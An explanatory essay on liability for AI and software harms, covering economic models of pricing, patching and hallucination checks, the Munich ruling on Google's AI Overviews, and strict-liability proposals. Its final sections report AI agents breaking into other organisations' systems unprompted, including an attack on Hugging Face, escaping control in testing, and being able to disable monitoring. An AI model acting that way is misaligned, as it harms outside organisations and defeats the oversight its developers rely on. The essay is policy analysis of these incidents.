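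Their shorter summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, is more negative about liability for losses and advises governments against it. Liability may lead the vendor to invest more in security, but the vendor also tends to raise its price so that it has fewer users and fewer losses to cover. People who stop using the software lose its benefits, and in most cases this loss outweighs the gain in security.

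Sharing the cost of patches works by changing what users do. For example, testing and installing a patch might cost a hospital $100,000, while leaving the flaw open would cost the hospital $80,000 in expected losses and other organisations on its network $60,000. The hospital won't install the patch, although it would prevent $140,000 in expected losses. If the vendor pays half the cost, the hospital will install it. August and Tunca suggest that vendors could share the cost by offering discounts to customers who agree to keep their software up to date.

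AI changes the conditions in the table. CSIS's *Who Pays?* notes that advanced models can find, exploit and patch known and unknown flaws with little human oversight. If attackers benefit more, zero-day attacks will become common, and sharing patching costs will look better than a standard. If programmes such as Glasswing let vendors find most flaws first, the opposite could happen. Whichever side finds more new flaws, attackers can turn published fixes into exploits, which is another reason to help users install patches quickly.

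a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* predicts something similar to August and Tunca's price increase. If AI developers regularly lost lawsuits over misuse, it expects them to limit their products' features and the people who can use them. But August and Tunca's vendor turns away customers who mainly need protecting, whereas an AI company worried about lawsuits would have most reason to turn away customers who might harm others. When the product writes exploits, this could be an improvement. For an ordinary chatbot, a16z's concern is stronger, since the supplier can't tell which customers are scammers and might exclude many honest people.

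### When attackers and defenders buy the same AI

An AI company may sell to a scammer, the bank he attacks and thousands of businesses uninvolved in the attack. Joshua Gans published a model of this market in October, and Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) gives its results. This model makes the AI provider liable for breaches, whereas his staged-access model made the bank liable.

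Liability raises the provider's costs and therefore the price that both attackers and defenders pay. Gans finds that when the target defends itself, a higher price makes both sides use less AI without changing how often attacks succeed. The target is better off, and society saves the resources the two sides would have used against each other.

Compensation, by contrast, gives a target less reason to prevent losses that it expects to recover. For example, in a textbook contest model simpler than Gans's, a bank could lose $100 million to an attacker who would gain the same amount, and the attacker's chance of success equals his share of what the two sides spend on AI.

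| | No compensation | Provider repays half the bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's spending on defence | $25 million | $11 million |
| Attacker's spending | $25 million | $22 million |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 50% | 67% |
| Attacker's expected profit | $25 million | $44 million |

If the price of AI doubled, the attacker and the bank would each buy half as much for the same money, and the attack would be as likely to succeed as before. But if the supplier must compensate the bank for its losses, the bank cuts its spending by more than half and the attack becomes more likely to succeed. The supplier's liability thus crowds out some of the bank's own defence. Gans concludes that liability can improve welfare even while increasing harm, and that its best level also depends on how many ordinary users the higher price drives away.

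Gans finds that more competition between AI providers can lower the best level of liability, even though it makes AI cheaper for attackers. The likely reason is that cheaper AI also makes it worthwhile for targets to defend themselves, and compensation weakens their incentive to do so. Whenever competition lowers the best level of liability in his model, targets defend themselves at that lower level. Under a monopoly, if access to AI for cybersecurity is held fixed, partial liability may be justified but full liability never is, provided that the service is worth offering.

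Gans also models guardrails that stop misuse without interfering with productive work. When competition is strong, society does best if every provider has them, but a provider can gain by removing its own. If removing them would bring in an extra $5 million a year, a provider will do so if it expects to pay $3 million in damages for the additional misuse, but not if it expects to pay $6 million. Gans finds that with enough productive users, high liability can lead every provider to keep its guardrails. A law requiring all providers to have them achieves the same result and makes liability redundant.

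Real guardrails are less precise and less reliable than this, so liability would still add to regulation, for example by giving suppliers a reason to improve safeguards that already meet the legal minimum.

In Gans's model, the bank cuts its defences because it expects compensation, not because the provider has to pay. A fine paid to the government would raise the provider's costs but leave the bank with as much to lose as before. Courts can also award less to victims who were careless, as they do in most US states, but they would have to decide how careful a bank should have been. The model also treats compensation as certain. A real bank that expected to spend years suing an AI company for an uncertain sum would probably not cut its fraud team by half.

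### When the person using the AI should pay

The Gans model is about deliberate attacks. For careless use, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) analyses whether the developer or the user should pay when a professional acts on a wrong answer. The professional, whom the paper calls the AI's operator, could be a doctor, an architect or a lawyer, such as the one in New York who cited six cases that ChatGPT had made up.

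In their model, the operator can pay to check an answer, and the developer can pay to make answers more reliable. Suppose an AI tells an architect that an unusual design is safe. Using the design would earn her $10,000, but it would cause $100,000 of harm if it were unsafe, and half of such designs are unsafe. When the AI hallucinates, its answer is no better than a coin toss. For $1,000 she can run a check that catches 80% of hallucinations, and each one she catches saves an expected $40,000.

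If the user is liable and the AI hallucinates 10% of the time, checking its output is worth $3,200 to her, so she pays for the check. If it hallucinates 1% of the time, the check is worth $320, so she doesn't. If the developer is liable instead, she has no financial reason to check at either rate, though she may still worry about her reputation. But if the developer is not liable, it has little reason to make the AI more reliable, because the user can't see how much it has invested in reliability.

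De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability is the better choice only when it gets people to check and their checks are critical. As AI becomes more accurate, holding the developer liable makes more sense. During this transition, an improvement in the technology may lead people to stop checking while it is still worthwhile. In the example, the architect stops once the hallucination rate drops below about 3%. If the rate fell from 4% to 3%, the share of answers containing a hallucination she missed would rise from 0.8% to 3%.

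The paper also considers making the developer pay only if the operator checked. This rule gives both a reason to be careful, and leaves even fewer situations in which operator liability is best. But courts would have to establish whether the operator really checked, which might be easy for a lawyer's citations and hard for someone who approved hundreds of an agent's commands. Making users liable for what they approve may not lead to much useful checking, since Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands, although real users facing liability would have more to lose than the testers did.

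Deliberate misusers won't restrain themselves under any liability rule. De Chiara and colleagues describe a model by Hay and Spier (2005) of products whose users harm other people. In the model, holding users solely liable works perfectly if they can pay for the harm and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. If they can't pay, it may be best for the manufacturer to cover the shortfall. If someone with $1,000 ran a $40,000 scam, the supplier would then owe $39,000.

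It may matter less which company in the supply chain pays first. Tsoy extends the model of travel agencies and their chatbot by making the developer liable for accidents. The developer may pass the cost on through higher fees and leave its investment in safety unchanged, because it already had a reason to prevent accidents that cost its customers money. When strangers bear the harm, as they usually do with misuse, neither company already had that reason, so making either one liable could change more.

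### Misuse and system failure in court

The law also distinguishes between someone misusing an AI system and the system failing by itself. If the system fails, the victim can blame the company directly, but if someone misuses it, the company can argue that somebody else caused the harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) suggests that a US company could be liable if it had no safeguards and its model failed, but might not be if it followed best practice and users deliberately got around its safeguards. There is no settled best practice for preventing such attacks, which makes it harder to show that a company fell short. A regulation that set minimum safeguards would give courts a standard to judge companies by, so regulation and liability would complement each other here.

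Ball makes the same distinction in his proposed liability shield. It would block only lawsuits over users' misuse, so a developer could still face claims over its own use of its models and over breaches of statutes such as consumer-protection laws.

Current cases involve both kinds of harm. California's investigation of xAI is about misuse, since users asked Grok for the images, but the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok* (2026) alleges that xAI appeared to be "facilitating" their production on a large scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in August, with claims that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. Florida's suit, described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), has ten counts,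 including negligence and strict liability.

Suppliers might also be sued for being too cautious. Gringras (2026) argues in *Defensive AI* that a developer that trained its model to withhold medical information could be liable for the omission. If courts agreed, the threat of lawsuits would discourage broad refusals as well as weak safeguards.

### Google's AI summaries and the gap in EU law

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishing companies to scams, which is a clear case of system failure. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court granted an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the summaries as Google's own content, so Google can't use the legal protections for companies that host or search other people's material. According to PPC Land's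 *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the summaries use their own wording, that they contained claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the summaries for themselves. The economics supports the court. The architect in the earlier example would check because she would have to pay for a mistake, but a person who reads that a publisher runs scams loses little by believing it. The publisher is harmed but can't correct the summary. Making Google liable therefore gives the party best able to prevent the error an incentive to do so, and it's unlikely to make the victims less careful.

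The ruling's reach is uncertain. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, emphasises how unusual the court's theory of liability is, and Tech Times reported in June that Google would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, welcomes the ruling and argues that companies should be responsible for their AI agents as they are for human staff. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. The real number is lower because not every search produces a summary, but it would still be very large.

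The reasoning doesn't carry over easily to misuse. A scam message is also text the model wrote, but the scammer asks for it and sends it to the victim under a false name.

The EU considered a law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made claims of both kinds easier. Someone suing over AI usually has to prove what the company did wrong, even though the company holds most of the evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on AI risks, the proposed directive addressed this burden of proof. De Chiara and colleagues say it would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of damage. This would have reduced Shavell's problem of injurers who escape paying, but the EU withdrew the proposal.

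The main remaining law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products and now covers software. According to the Future of Life Institute, it covers physical harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted data. A fraud victim who has lost only money would probably receive no compensation under it, and a court might not consider a chatbot defective just because it wrote a persuasive letter.

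In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's work on technology, has said that the AI Act is sufficient. The Act lets the Commission demand information and fine companies, but fines don't compensate a business that an agent has broken into.

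### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

American law imposes strict liability for activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. A company that blasts rock with dynamite, for example, pays for the damage it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI similarly. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full amount from either.

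Under strict liability, judges and juries don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. Strict liability also makes a company consider whether to offer a product at all. In the earlier safety-spending example, a company spent $26 million and a 10% chance of $100 million in harm remained. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing for that remaining risk. Under strict liability with full compensation, it expects to pay another $10 million, so it would sell the product only if the product earned more than $36 million.

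The comparison with dynamite fits system failure better than misuse. A company that tests its own hacking agents is like the blaster, but a company whose customer runs a scam is more like the seller of the dynamite. Porcaro nevertheless considers both, and mentions scams that rely on a hosted model as a possible test case. He admits that courts might refuse, because they have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that threaten physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. The rule is state law, so legislators could change it one state at a time. In Gans's model, targets defend themselves less when they can rely on compensation. Joint liability would give them that assurance, unless courts reduced compensation for careless victims.

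Other legal scholars prefer to keep negligence as the main rule. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan defends it with qualifications, and observes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, will largely govern AI development until there is stronger regulation. Writing for LawAI, Weil himself accepts that liability works poorly for harms too large for any company to pay for, if smaller disasters are unlikely to come first as a warning. Companies' inability to pay for the harm they cause is the second of Shavell's reasons for regulation, and compulsory insurance only partly solves the problem.

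### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Nobody had told the agents to break in, so this too is a case of system failure. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

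Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones. Court-ordered changes would work much like regulation, except that a judge would write the rules for one company after an accident. Giving up profits would avoid the weakness that Gans identifies, because OpenAI would lose money without covering the losses of companies like Hugging Face. Those companies would still have reason to protect their systems.

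The case also shows how liability can discourage companies from sharing information. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators full details. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint also cites reports that OpenAI chose to publish, including one about agents that could disable its monitoring, so another developer might conclude that it's safer to publish less. A legal duty to report serious incidents, such as the one in SB 53, reduces this problem because a company that doesn't report them breaks the law.
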